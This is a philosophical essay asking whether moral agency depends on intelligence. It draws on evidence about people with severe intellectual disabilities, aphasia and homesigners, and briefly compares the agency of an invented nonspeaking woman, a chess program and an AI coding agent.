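# Does moral agency depend on intelligence? Evidence from people with developmental disabilities

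## The question and the terms it turns on

Moral agency is the capacity to act in ways that are morally right or wrong and that reflect well or badly on whoever acts. Philosophers have often tied it to reasoning, which suggests that a being with very little intelligence would have little or no moral agency. Yet some people with developmental disabilities who score at the bottom of intelligence tests and do not speak seem to treat the people around them well or badly. If they are moral agents, then a person's intelligence does not determine whether they are a moral agent, and the same may be true of machines.

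Joan, an invented example, is a forty-five-year-old woman with a severe intellectual disability who lives in a group home. She does not speak, though she seems to understand much of what people say to her. One evening her housemate Pat gets bad news and sits crying. Joan puts a hand on Pat's back and leaves it there until the crying stops. A week later Pat takes Joan's usual chair, and Joan hits her in the face. Joan spends the next hour in the hallway, then brings Pat a biscuit. The example fits the clinical picture. According to the National Academies' *Mental Disorders and Disabilities Among Low-Income Children* (2015), people with severe intellectual disability often understand speech but otherwise have limited communication skills.

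The staff would probably say that Joan was kind the first time and sorry the second. Observation could partly settle whether they are right. Joan may have come over because Pat was upset, or because crying is an unpleasant noise and touching people has stopped it before. She may have brought the biscuit to make amends, or to end an awkward hour. Someone who watched her for a year could see whether she also comforts people who cry silently, and whether she comforts people even when she has to give something up to do it. But no amount of observation could settle how much a person has to understand before putting a hand on someone's back counts as moral conduct.

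### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is a being that does things on purpose. Joan is an agent when she crosses the kitchen, but not when she slips on the floor. Some philosophers define agency more broadly. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, count a bacterium as an agent because it steers towards nutrients and away from harm. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency is more demanding because it requires the ability to act for reasons. On the usual theories, that ability requires beliefs, desires and intentions.

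A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be morally right or wrong and can reflect well or badly on it. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is an agent, since it acts on purpose, but not a moral agent, since it does not deserve blame for theft. Semler lists several things that writers have meant by "moral agent", including having moral obligations, being competent in moral matters, being answerable to others and deserving praise or blame, and notes that it seems a being could have at least some of these without the others. Semler defines a moral agent as a being that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. A moral reason is a fact that counts morally for or against an act, such as the fact that it would hurt someone.

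A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Someone who burns a cat for fun wrongs the cat, but a cat that spends twenty minutes killing a mouse wrongs nobody, although it acts on purpose and the mouse suffers. A six-month-old infant who pulls someone's hair also causes pain without doing wrong, and has a claim to food, warmth and protection that no adult may ignore. Adults owe concern to both the infant and the cat, though neither owes any in return.

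Philosophers commonly ascribe to Kant a view that rejects this separation. On that view, only rational agents can have direct moral claims on anyone, so all moral patients are moral agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* discusses a related symmetry condition, on which a being has claims on others only if others can have claims on it. It notes that this condition would exclude infants, young children and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. That seems a good reason to reject the condition.

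The encyclopedia's subject is moral status, the standing that gives a being rights against others. Philosophers arguing about animals and abortion have long used people with severe cognitive disabilities as test cases, asking whether a lack of self-consciousness or practical rationality lowers a being's moral status. Whether Joan is a moral agent is a separate question. Without the symmetry condition, other people would owe Joan just as much even if she were found not to be a moral agent.

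Some critics object to the inquiry itself. An abstract in Biopolitical Philosophy's *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) argues that philosophers should stop rehashing what is wrong with "impaired agents" and ask disabled people what they think about their own agency. This is sound advice on method, and many people with milder intellectual disabilities can answer in words. Joan cannot, so the evidence has to come from what she does and from the people who know her, who may be inclined to interpret her behavior generously.

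### Intelligence and intellectual disability

General intelligence is the broad ability to reason, learn and solve new problems. IQ tests estimate it by comparing a person's answers with those of other people of the same age. Test-makers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below the average. If scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 2.3% of people score below 70.

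A diagnosis of intellectual disability requires more than a low IQ score. *Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability*, from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), requires significant limits in both intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour, beginning before the age of 22. Adaptive behaviour covers everyday skills such as handling money and time, getting on with people, washing, dressing and using a telephone. The American Psychiatric Association estimates that about 1% of people have an intellectual disability, less than half the 2.3% who would score below 70 on a bell curve. One likely reason is that some people with low scores manage daily life well enough to fall outside the definition. In American law, the diagnosis can exempt a defendant from the death penalty.

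AAIDD includes "social responsibility" and the ability to follow rules and obey laws among the social skills that are part of adaptive behaviour. Part of the diagnosis therefore measures something close to moral conduct. If a study finds that people with intellectual disabilities act less responsibly than others, the result might partly reflect how the disability is defined. Testing whether moral agency depends on intelligence requires looking at intellectual functioning separately from adaptive behaviour.

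Clinicians divide intellectual disability into four levels. The National Academies give these approximate figures, with IQ ranges from DSM-IV, an earlier edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual:

| Level | Approximate IQ | Share of cases | Support in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50–69 | 85% | Can live independently with minimal help |
| Moderate | 36–49 | 10% | Moderate help, for instance in a group home |
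| Severe | 20–35 | 3.5% | Daily help with self-care, and supervision for safety |
| Profound | Below 20 | 1.5% | Care around the clock |

The IQ column is less exact than it looks. The manual's next edition, DSM-5, dropped IQ ranges and grades severity by daily skills. One reason to do this for the lower levels is that IQ tests have too few easy questions. When someone can answer almost none of them, the score shows little more than that the person is near the bottom, which psychologists call a floor effect. The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, sets the severe level at about four standard deviations below the average, which corresponds to an IQ of 40. Its entry, reproduced in World Of Taxonomy's *Disorder of intellectual development, severe*, separates severe from profound disability by adaptive behaviour alone, because existing IQ tests cannot reliably distinguish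 them.

A bell curve puts only about 3 people in 100,000 below an IQ of 40. But if 1% of people have an intellectual disability and 5% of those are at the severe or profound level, the real figure is roughly 50 in 100,000. The curve does not account for cases caused by chromosomal conditions, infections and brain injuries around birth. A reported IQ of 25 is therefore closer to a clinical estimate than to a measured score such as 85.

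The level of disability also doesn't determine how well a particular person gets on with others. Drijver, Didden and Schuengel (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of the Diagnostic Instrument on Adaptive Behaviour*, tested a new scale on 73 adults in Dutch residential care. Staff rated each person's skills, giving averages on a scale from 1 (almost none) to 5 (almost complete mastery). On social skills, the moderate group averaged 2.93, the severe group 2.30 and the profound group 1.44. But individual averages within the severe group ran from 1.23 to 3.70, so at least one person with a severe disability scored above the moderate group's average. The groups overlapped even though the diagnosticians who assigned people to levels had already taken adaptive behaviour into account.

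Developmental disability is the wider category. It includes any lasting disability that begins in childhood, such as autism or cerebral palsy, and it need not lower intelligence. A man with cerebral palsy may be unable to speak because he cannot control the muscles involved, yet understand everything he hears. "Nonspeaking" means that someone has little or no usable speech, however much they understand. If this man comforts a friend, that is not evidence that moral agency is possible without much intelligence, because he may be as intelligent as anyone else.

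### Three claims about how much intelligence matters

People who disagree about whether moral agency depends on intelligence may have different kinds of dependence in mind, and evidence against one kind may not count against another.

The most extreme position, that moral agency needs no intelligence at all, is hard to believe if taken literally. To comfort Pat because Pat is upset, Joan has to notice that Pat is upset and have some idea that a hand on the back will help. That takes a little ability to learn and to make sense of a situation.

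The more modest threshold view holds that moral agency requires some minimum of intelligence but does not increase with intelligence above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a concept with the same structure in the debate over moral status, using the philosopher John Rawls's example of a circle, whose interior points lie at different distances from the edge but are all equally inside. On the threshold view, someone who just meets the minimum is as much a moral agent as a professor of ethics. Its defenders need to explain where the minimum lies and why a small difference in ability at that point should make such a large difference in standing.

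Others hold that moral agency increases with intelligence at every level. In *Agency and Disability*, Timpe (2018) argues that agency comes in degrees because the capacities that make it up do, including volition, emotion, control of the body and the ability to evaluate reasons. He cites other philosophers who think the same of moral agency in particular. This does not show that moral agency increases with intelligence, because its degrees can depend on other capacities. Self-control, for example, is on Timpe's list, and tiredness weakens it. A surgeon has less self-control at the end of a double shift than at the start, and a change in intelligence is not the reason. Being more of a moral agent is also different from being better at working out what to do. A clever person foresees more of the consequences of an act and so may have more to answer for, which is compatible with the threshold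 view.

If Joan is a moral agent, then any minimum level of intelligence for moral agency lies at or below hers. No human case could show that there is no minimum, because everyone who acts on purpose has some intelligence. Joan's case alone does not refute the claim that moral agency grows with intelligence, since a defender can reply that she is a moral agent to a small degree. Answering that reply would also require looking at the high end of the intelligence scale.

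### The argument from people to machines

The following argument does look at both ends, and then draws a conclusion about artificial agents:

1. Some people with very low intelligence and no speech act for moral reasons.
2. Whoever acts for moral reasons is a moral agent.
3. Some highly intelligent people have impaired moral agency.
4. So intelligence is a poor guide to moral agency in machines.

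One secure case would be enough to make premise 1 true. The person must really have very low intelligence, must act on purpose, and must act because of something that matters morally, such as another person's distress. These requirements are hard to meet together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that even direct assessments may overlook unusual forms of thinking, especially in people who do not speak, and that the absence of a behaviour is weak evidence that a capacity is missing. It reports that Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose own daughter has a severe cognitive disability, sees no reason to assume that any human being has a disability that limits or precludes capacities such as self-consciousness and practical rationality. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks it very likely that some do, because brain development is continuous and can stop at any point. If caution like Kittay's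 is right about Joan, she may understand far more than her score suggests, which would make her a worse example for premise 1.

No experiment can establish premise 2 by itself, because the premise is true only if acting for moral reasons is sufficient for moral agency, and that depends on what moral agency is. It is not sufficient on the account that Formosa and colleagues call standard, which also requires a moral agent to be capable of rational deliberation and familiar with moral concepts. Semler requires moral concepts too, and argues that toddlers are not moral agents because they lack them. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, requires much less. He describes a basic moral agency that takes little more than the ability to have desires about other people's mental states, such as wanting Pat to stop being sad, and tentatively dates it to about 18 months of age. A more demanding kind, in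 which people use moral reasons to guide and justify what they do, develops no earlier than about three and a half years.

The classification that Drijver and colleagues used matches severe intellectual disability to a mental age of two to four years, which would put Joan above the lower of Nailer's two ages and close to the higher one. This comparison is shaky, because Drijver and colleagues caution that such age equivalents may misrepresent how unevenly people with severe disabilities develop, and because Joan has spent forty-five years among other people, which no toddler has. Premise 2 may also be true in one sense and false in another, since Joan's kindness might reflect well on her even if it would be unfair to demand that she apologize for the blow.

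Premise 3 requires evidence of people who score well on intelligence tests but whose capacity to recognise moral reasons, or to be moved by them, is weak or absent. Examples of clever people behaving badly are not enough. An accountant who plans a fraud for years, knowing exactly whom it will ruin, is still fully a moral agent, which is why people blame him. Together with premise 1, premise 3 would establish what psychologists call a double dissociation, in which each capacity is present in some people in whom the other is weak.

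Even then, the conclusion (4) would not follow by logic alone. Some short people play professional basketball and some tall people play badly, yet height is still a fair guide to who will make the team. Intelligence would be a poor guide to moral agency in machines only if the two are weakly related in general, or if whatever links them in people is missing in machines. The second possibility is easy to imagine, because a child learns to reason and to care about other people over the same years and largely from the same people, while a machine may acquire its abilities in a quite different way. The argument also assumes that a machine can act on purpose, and Formosa and colleagues denied in 2025 that the AI systems of the time could.

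## How much intelligence acting on purpose requires

Whether Joan or a machine acts on purpose depends partly on how strictly we define "acting on purpose". The loosest accounts of agency include bacteria, while the strictest would exclude many adults for much of the day. The accounts also differ widely in how much intelligence they require.

### From swimming towards light to living by a plan

A being that pursues a goal keeps working towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in its way. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, counts anything as minimally goal-directed if crediting it with goals helps to predict, understand or control what it does. All living things pass this test, but a table and a pocket calculator do not. Passing requires very little intelligence. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a sponge larva that has only the precursor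 of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle.

It would be odd to say that the larva does these things on purpose. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, illustrates what is missing with an imagined bee that senses nectar behind a barrier it cannot pass and keeps flying at the barrier. An intentional agent, in O'Brien's sense, must be able to change course when it meets an obstacle. To do this, it must update its information about its surroundings and have desires that can stop motivating it when the world makes them impossible to satisfy. O'Brien's hungry cat can do this. It stalks a pigeon, sees a large dog approaching, retreats to lie in the sun and watches whether the dog moves off. Finding the dog threatening is enough to stop the cat, which never judges that chasing the pigeon would be a mistake.

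Most philosophers start from a theory that goes back to Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains it, someone acts intentionally when mental states such as beliefs and desires cause the act in the right way. A man turns on the light because he wants to see and believes that the switch will help. If he also alerts a burglar he knew nothing about, he does not do that on purpose. On this theory, an agent must be able to represent a goal and a means to it, and connect the two. Davidson thought that only beings with language could have beliefs and desires of this kind, which would mean that anyone without language cannot act intentionally. Others ascribe beliefs and desires to a creature without language whenever that best explains its behaviour. Their rule seems better, because Davidson's implies that a baby who crawls round a sofa to reach a ball does not,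 strictly speaking, want the ball.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they care which of their desires move them. He contrasted two drug addicts. One wishes he did not want the drug but takes it anyway. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has never considered whether he wants to want it. According to Pomona College's notes on the paper, wantons include all nonhuman animals, young children and some adults, and a wanton can be perfectly rational. Being a person in Frankfurt's sense therefore requires an ability to think about one's own mental states. Being good at solving problems, such as how to get the drug, does not guarantee that ability.

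In Michael Bratman's account, full-blown agency also involves "self-governing policies", which are lasting commitments about which desires to treat as reasons. Someone who has decided not to drink on weekdays, for example, doesn't treat wanting a glass of wine on Tuesday as a reason to have one. Such a policy requires a long memory, some of Frankfurt's kind of reflection, and the ability to picture the future. Timpe quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's remark that some people with intellectual disabilities may be unable to imagine the futures that are realistically open to them. Some philosophers describe a further level, rational agency, which requires abstract reasoning because it involves asking whether one's desires are justified and adopting principles as rules of conduct.

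People can act on purpose without meeting Frankfurt's or Bratman's conditions. The addict who hates his craving still takes the drug on purpose, and a woman who gets up for a glass of water needs no policy about water. The philosopher David Velleman would dispute the first example, because he argues that when someone disowns the desire that moves him, the standard theory leaves the agent out of the act. Alfred Mele replies that such a person still takes part in the act, though defectively. Mele seems right, because if the addict took no part, he would have nothing to regret. The relevant standard for Joan is therefore roughly the one that O'Brien's cat meets.

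### Disabilities and the parts of agency

Even this modest kind of agency has several parts, and a person can lose the use of one while keeping others. Timpe argues for this using particular disabilities, such as Parkinson's disease. People with Parkinson's often have trouble starting a movement, but they have much less trouble when someone else tells them to move. A fire alarm can get a person who was frozen a moment earlier to move almost normally for a minute or so. The basic pathways for voluntary movement must therefore be intact. The disease has weakened the person's ability to activate them unprompted, and someone can lose this ability without becoming any less intelligent.

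Frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front and sides of the brain, can affect a different part of agency. It flattens some people's emotions, so that they lose empathy and more often fail to comfort even close relatives in distress. Timpe notes that in some cases these changes may matter more than the damage to thinking. The disease is a less clear example than Parkinson's because it also damages thinking. Intellectual disability, by contrast, tends to affect learning and planning.

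Timpe also argues that what people manage to do depends on their surroundings. A person's act can still be their own when other people or devices do part of the work, as when a friend helps them talk through a decision. This matters most for people who can barely move, see or speak. They have few ways to affect anything, so an observer may wrongly conclude that they have no aims. One way to find out whether they do is to give them a way to act.

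### Working a switch for music

Lancioni (2025), in *A Technology System to Help People With Multiple Disabilities*, reports such a trial with eight adults aged 27 to 48, all with severe to profound intellectual disabilities. None spoke or had any formal way of communicating. Six were blind and the other two could see very little. Their self-care skills were typical of children aged from under one to just over two. Each person sat at a desk with two ordinary objects fixed to it, such as a sponge and a small box, and a webcam registered every new touch. In some phases a touch brought ten seconds of music or another stimulus the person had seemed to enjoy, while in others it brought nothing.

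| Phase | Effect of a touch | Average touches in a five-minute session, from the least to the most active person |
|---|---|---|
| First baseline | None | About 3 to 6.5 |
| First intervention | Ten seconds of music | About 10 to 18 |
| Second baseline | None | About 2 to 10 |
| Control | None, with music playing throughout | Still low, and falling for several people |
| Second intervention | Ten seconds of music | About 13 to 19.5 |

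The system ignored touches made while music was already playing, so nobody could score much above 30 touches. The most active person scored 19.5, which meant music played for about 65% of the session.

The control phase tested whether music excites people and makes them move more. If it did, they should have touched the objects often when the music played continuously, but they did not. The results do not fit a reflex either, since a reflex such as a knee jerk does not become more frequent because it turns on music.

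Conditioning is harder to exclude. Dung distinguishes habits from goal-directed control. A person acting from habit has learned that touching the sponge is a good thing to do at this desk, and need not have the music in mind. A person using goal-directed control represents the music, values it and expects the touch to bring it. The low numbers in the control phase fit both explanations, because that phase came immediately after one in which touching had brought nothing, so a habit would already have faded. Psychologists usually tell the two apart by making the outcome less attractive and checking whether the behaviour drops before the subject can learn anything new. Lancioni could have done this by playing someone's favourite song all morning and then counting touches with the sound off, but the study included no such test.

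Saunders and Saunders (2012), in *Teaching Individuals to Signal for Assistance in a Timely Manner*, came closer by reversing the rule. Their eight participants, aged 15 to 50, had disabilities too severe for standard intelligence tests. In some sessions, holding a switch down kept a music player or a vibrating tube running. In others, the device ran by itself and holding the switch down turned it off. All eight held the switch down for longer when that kept the device on. When the rule alternated from one session to the next, they did so in at least five out of six pairs of sessions. A fixed habit of pressing would have carried over into the sessions where pressing turned the device off. They may have learned a new habit within each session, which lasted 20 minutes for most of them, but their behaviour did change with the switch's effect.

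Some people controlled their devices better than others. Four kept them running more than 70% of the time. One woman showed hardly any control, since she held the switch down an average of 13% of the time when that turned music on and 14% when it turned music off.

In the last stage, the researchers secretly turned off a running device. Pressing the switch now played a recording of "Help me", and an assistant turned the device back on. Only four people learned to do this reliably. They may not have understood the words or been asking anyone for anything, since for them a press simply brought the music back. The failures are ambiguous too. Two of the people who failed worked the switch by turning their heads, and it was hard to position correctly from day to day. One of them visibly tired, so her neck may have been the problem.

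Choosing between things is better evidence of purpose than repeating one response. Lancioni, Singh and colleagues (2006), in *A microswitch-based programme to enable a boy with multiple disabilities*, worked with a nine-year-old who could move little more than his eyebrows. In each session a computer gave him 30 two- or three-second previews of different stimuli. If he moved his eyebrows, the stimulus came on for 25 seconds. If he did nothing, the computer went on to the next preview. He mostly picked stimuli that he was thought to like and let the others pass. He did the same six and ten weeks later, and with stimuli he had not met in training. However, pleasant sounds may simply have made his eyebrows move. We also can't tell from the description "multiple disabilities" how much he understood, so his case is weaker evidence about low intelligence than the adults' cases are.

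Other studies gave people more than one thing to do. In *A microswitch-aided program to enable people with extensive multiple disabilities* (Lancioni, Singh and colleagues, 2022), ten people with profound disabilities could get music, voices or vibration by making either of two movements. Half came to use both movements more, and the rest mainly favoured one. All six adults in *Teaching individuals with profound multiple disabilities to access preferred stimuli* (Tam, Phillips and Mudford, 2011) learned to work two switches. In *Teaching choice making during social interactions to students with profound multiple disabilities* (Kennedy and Haring, 1993), three out of four students learned to use a switch to request a change of activity while they spent time with nondisabled peers. This comes close to the missing test, because people usually ask for a change when what they have has lost its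 appeal.

*Basic Technology to Support Stimulation Access, Activity, and Correct Posture* (Lancioni, 2026) also shows how far a device can make up for weak planning. Nine adults with severe or severe-to-profound disabilities alternated between choosing music on one of two switches and doing light exercise, such as putting objects into a tall carton. Their individual averages for starting the music without an assistant's guidance ranged from 94.7% to 99.4%. But a smartphone told them what to do at each stage and repeated the instruction every ten seconds until they did it, so they chose and carried out the steps without having to keep track of the order.

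These studies make it likely that some people with profound intellectual disabilities act on purpose, at least in the way O'Brien's cat does. The evidence is weaker for any single participant than for the group, and little of it bears on whether any of them reflect on what they want.

### Joan, a chess program and a coding agent

Dung describes agency along five dimensions and does not combine them into a single score. His account can be used to compare agents as different as Joan and a computer program.

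- **Goal-directedness** begins with behaviour that goals help to predict. At a high level, the agent works out which act will lead to the outcome it values most.
- **Autonomy** is the ability to get going without someone else's prompting. At a high level it includes learning, and acquiring goals that no designer supplied.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world directly, without another person carrying out the act.
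- **Planning** depends on how far ahead the agent can arrange its steps, provided that it has learned how one step leads to another.
- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons. Dung holds that having beliefs, together with the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, is enough for this. He leaves open whether a being could act for reasons without such reflection.

The table applies these definitions to Joan, to a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and to an AI coding agent, which writes and runs software to complete a task. Dung does not rate these three, and some entries are guesses.

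| Dimension | Joan | Chess program | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Many goals, such as getting her chair back | Winning the game | The user's task, with sub-goals it forms itself |
| Autonomy | Starts things unprompted and acquires new likes | Waits for a game, but learned its own way of playing | Waits for a task, then works largely unaided |
| Efficacy | Direct, within the limits of her body | Only on the board | Direct on files and programs |
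| Planning | Probably short-range | Many moves ahead, in chess alone | Long series of steps within a task |
| Intentionality | Probably has beliefs; may or may not reflect on them | No sign of reflection | Can state and revise reasons; whether they are its own is disputed |

Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI agents and leave the agents to choose mainly sub-goals and plans. By contrast, nobody gave Joan the goal of sitting in a particular chair. Dung wrote that language models that only produce text have no efficacy, because a person has to act on what they write. A coding agent that changes files and runs programs does have some.

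Dung ranks A above B in overall agency only when A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Joan scores above the chess program on autonomy and efficacy, and the program scores above her on planning, so neither has more agency than the other. Joan and the coding agent cannot be ranked either, since she sets her own aims and it plans much further ahead. A ranking by intelligence, however, would put the coding agent first by a wide margin, and Joan would probably come ahead of the chess program, which can only play chess.

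It is hard to see what would justify combining the five scores into one, since that would require deciding how much looking twelve moves ahead counts relative to wanting a chair of one's own. Chai and Railton also describe agents along several dimensions and decline to rank them on a single scale, although their list of seven dimensions is different and includes learning. Dung claims that planning, autonomy, efficacy and intentionality are conceptually independent of one another, but in practice some of them may usually occur together. He expects long-range planning, for example, to increase with general intelligence in both animals and machines.

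### Linking means to ends

An obvious objection to separating agency from intelligence is that if every purposeful act links a means to an end, every agent has some intelligence. To play music with a switch, for example, a person has to learn that the switch turns the music on, and learning is part of what intelligence means.

Acting on purpose requires some intelligence. Dung says that even the simplest forms of planning and intentionality need a non-trivial degree of it. Chai and Railton argue that agency and intelligence evolved together, because a creature that acts can learn from the difference between what it expected and what happened. But this only sets a minimum, as the threshold view allows. Similarly, British drivers must be able to read a number plate from 20 metres away, but being able to read it from 60 metres doesn't make someone more of a driver.

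The objection also confuses one particular ability with general intelligence. People who could not take an intelligence test at all made the single link between a touch and a song. Conversely, Chai and Railton point out that researchers do not usually count systems that predict protein structures as agents. Such a system solves a hard scientific problem but takes no action. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving the eyes, may be highly intelligent but lack efficacy, in Dung's terms.

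Those who think that agency grows with intelligence can reply that a clever person has more means available and so can do more things on purpose. A lawyer, for example, can contest a will, and Joan cannot. But having a wider range of acts does not make each act more purposeful. When Joan hits Pat over the chair, she may be acting just as purposefully as the lawyer who files the papers. Planning is a better case for their view. If agency required the kind of policies Bratman describes, it would probably increase with intelligence over much of the range. Acting on purpose does not require such policies, so the threshold view fits it even if long-term planning is a matter of degree.

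The switch studies give a rough idea of the minimum intelligence needed to act on purpose. Saunders and Saunders cite earlier work in which 39 of 50 adults with profound disabilities pressed a switch more when it was connected to a device. Some of the other 11 may have been unable to learn the connection, while others may have disliked the device or found the switch hard to use. If most people with profound disabilities can learn to act for a result they want, Joan, whose disability is severe, is probably above the minimum. Comforting Pat may take more intelligence, since Joan has to connect what she does with how Pat feels.

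This estimate assumes that the people in the studies have very low intelligence. In Lancioni's 2025 study, psychologists at the eight participants' care centres estimated the level of disability because formal testing was impossible.

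## Speech, language and intelligence in people who do not speak

An estimate of this kind can be badly wrong when a person does not speak. Someone may be silent because of trouble with the mouth muscles, language or thinking, and an ordinary IQ test can give a low score in all three cases. Joan is an example of moral agency with little intelligence only if her trouble is mainly with thinking.

### Four abilities that can come apart

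Speaking, understanding language, thinking and doing well on an IQ test develop together in most children, so people tend to treat each as a sign of the others. Several conditions affect some of these abilities but not others. Cerebral palsy can prevent speech without impairing understanding. In apraxia of speech, the muscles are strong enough, but the brain has trouble planning the sequence of movements that makes a word. A child with apraxia may lick an ice cream easily but pronounce "lick" differently each time.

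Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) explain in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* why speech can fail while language remains intact. One area at the front of the brain plans the movements of speech and does not respond to what words mean. A separate network, spread over much of the left side of the brain, handles words and grammar, whether someone is listening, reading or watching signs. An injury to the speech-planning area need not harm this network.

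People with global aphasia, usually after a large stroke, lose almost all ability to produce or understand language. Fedorenko told Scientific American that these severe cases are the most informative for testing whether people can think without language. In severe intellectual disability, by contrast, thinking itself is limited. People can also speak fluently despite an intellectual disability, as many with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, do. Fedorenko and colleagues describe language as close to typical in Down syndrome as well, but this seems too generous because many people with Down syndrome have marked trouble with grammar.

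| Condition | Speaking | Understanding language | Thinking | Likely result on an ordinary IQ test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy affecting speech | Little or none | Can be normal | Can be normal | Too low if the person must speak or point |
| Apraxia of speech | Little, or hard to follow | Can be normal | Can be normal | Too low on spoken answers |
| Global aphasia | Almost none | Almost none | Sometimes largely preserved | Near zero on verbal parts, sometimes normal on the rest |
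| Severe intellectual disability | Usually limited | Often better than speech | Limited | Very low, and imprecise |

### Thinking after the loss of language

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain. None could reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". But all three could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, where order matters in the same way, and work out sums with brackets inside brackets.

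One of the three, a man the researchers call S.A., took part in another study about twenty years later, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026). He and a second man, G.S., saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to the next list. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as many as people without brain damage find. On a test of completing visual patterns, S.A. scored 2.3 standard deviations above the average for his age and G.S. scored 1.8 above, which would be about 135 and 127 on the IQ scale.

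Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults while they judged whether short arguments were valid. The language areas responded to the sentences, as they would to any text, but no more strongly to hard inferences than to easy ones. Other brain areas did respond to the difficulty of the inference.

These men still had some language. In 2005, S.A. matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures. The results are therefore better evidence for reasoning without grammar than for reasoning without words.

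Larger groups of patients seem to do less well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. The patients with aphasia averaged 35% on a task of arranging pictures to tell a story, and the others averaged 61%. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant on a task that takes less reasoning, spotting what is missing from a drawing. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps because people talk themselves through a problem.

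Kean and colleagues answer that strokes that damage the language areas often also damage neighbouring areas that people use to reason. This seems true of Baldo's patients. Those with aphasia had lost about four times as much brain tissue on average as those without it, and although Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this, a difference that large is hard to adjust for fully. In any case, one man who reasons well without grammar shows that it is possible, no matter how many other patients lose both.

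Evidence conflicts on whether people who lose language can still think about other people's minds, the kind of thinking that matters most for moral conduct. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia who could still work out what someone else believed. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* describes 14 people who were losing their language to a degenerative disease. They did worse than healthy people at following silent stories about a character with a false belief, and those with the most trouble repeating sentences tended to do worst. But a degenerative disease, like a large stroke, may damage more than language, so the loss of language may not explain their difficulty.

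### Growing up without a language

Adults with aphasia had decades of language before they lost it. They may have needed language to learn arithmetic, or to learn that people can be mistaken, and then kept that knowledge after losing language. The Psychologist made this point about Varley's three patients. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull goes further, disagreeing with Fedorenko and colleagues and arguing that language creates thoughts. Studies of aphasia cannot rule out that it does so in childhood. Joan has never had full command of a language, so in this respect she is more like people who grew up without one.

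Some deaf children cannot hear speech and never meet anyone who signs. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, such people can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four adults in Nicaragua who had grown up this way and had invented their own gestures, called homesigns, to communicate with their families. All four could work out what a person across a table saw.

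They then took a false-belief test that needs hardly any language. Each saw three plates holding one, two and four biscuits, chose the plate of four, and discovered those biscuits were ceramic fakes. Then a newcomer arrived, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. The right answer was the plate of four, because the newcomer did not know about the fakes. All four homesigners predicted the plate of two. They also failed a similar test using a matchbox with a key inside.

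The sample is tiny, and the test is harder than it sounds. Four of eight hearing adults with little or no schooling failed the biscuit test, and so did three of six people who used a young Nicaraguan sign language. If each homesigner had also had a 50% chance of passing, all four would still have failed one time in sixteen. There is some support from larger groups, though. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children who learn language late also understand false beliefs late, even on tests that use very little language. Baldo and colleagues describe "Chelsea", a deaf woman who first encountered language at 32. She did well on several visual tasks but poorly on those that needed reasoning.

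Nothing here suggests that people need language to notice that someone is upset. Gagne and Coppola report that the homesigners got on easily with both friends and strangers. Joan doesn't have to understand false beliefs to comfort Pat. But if Pat had taken the chair without knowing it was Joan's, Joan might be unable to tell an honest mistake from an insult, and that would affect how much she is to blame for the blow.

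### Why a low IQ score can mislead

Many IQ questions call for a spoken answer, such as the meaning of a word. Someone with apraxia may know the meaning and still score zero. *Under pressure*, a study of people with aphasia after a stroke, recommends tests that depend little on language, because errors on a verbal test may come from the language disorder itself. The standard procedure for the pattern test in that study includes spoken instructions, but a tester can demonstrate the task instead, as Gagne and Coppola did. The pattern test put S.A. near the top of the scale, whereas a verbal test would probably put him near the bottom.

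Pointing also causes problems. The pattern test that S.A. took offers five possible answers to each question, and Kean and colleagues stopped it after three wrong answers. If a woman with cerebral palsy knew every answer but her hand kept landing on the neighbouring picture, her test could end within minutes. She might do better with a switch or an eye-tracking camera, but test-makers set the scale using people who pointed or spoke, so the tester could not be sure what IQ her answers corresponded to.

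Very low scores are unreliable both because tests have too few easy questions and because so few people score that low. Test-makers set the scale by giving a new test to a sample of the population, often about 2,000 people. If roughly 50 people in 100,000 have an IQ below 40, a sample of that size would include about one of them. The test-makers would have almost no data for deciding how an IQ of 35 differs from one of 25, and many tests report no score below 40.

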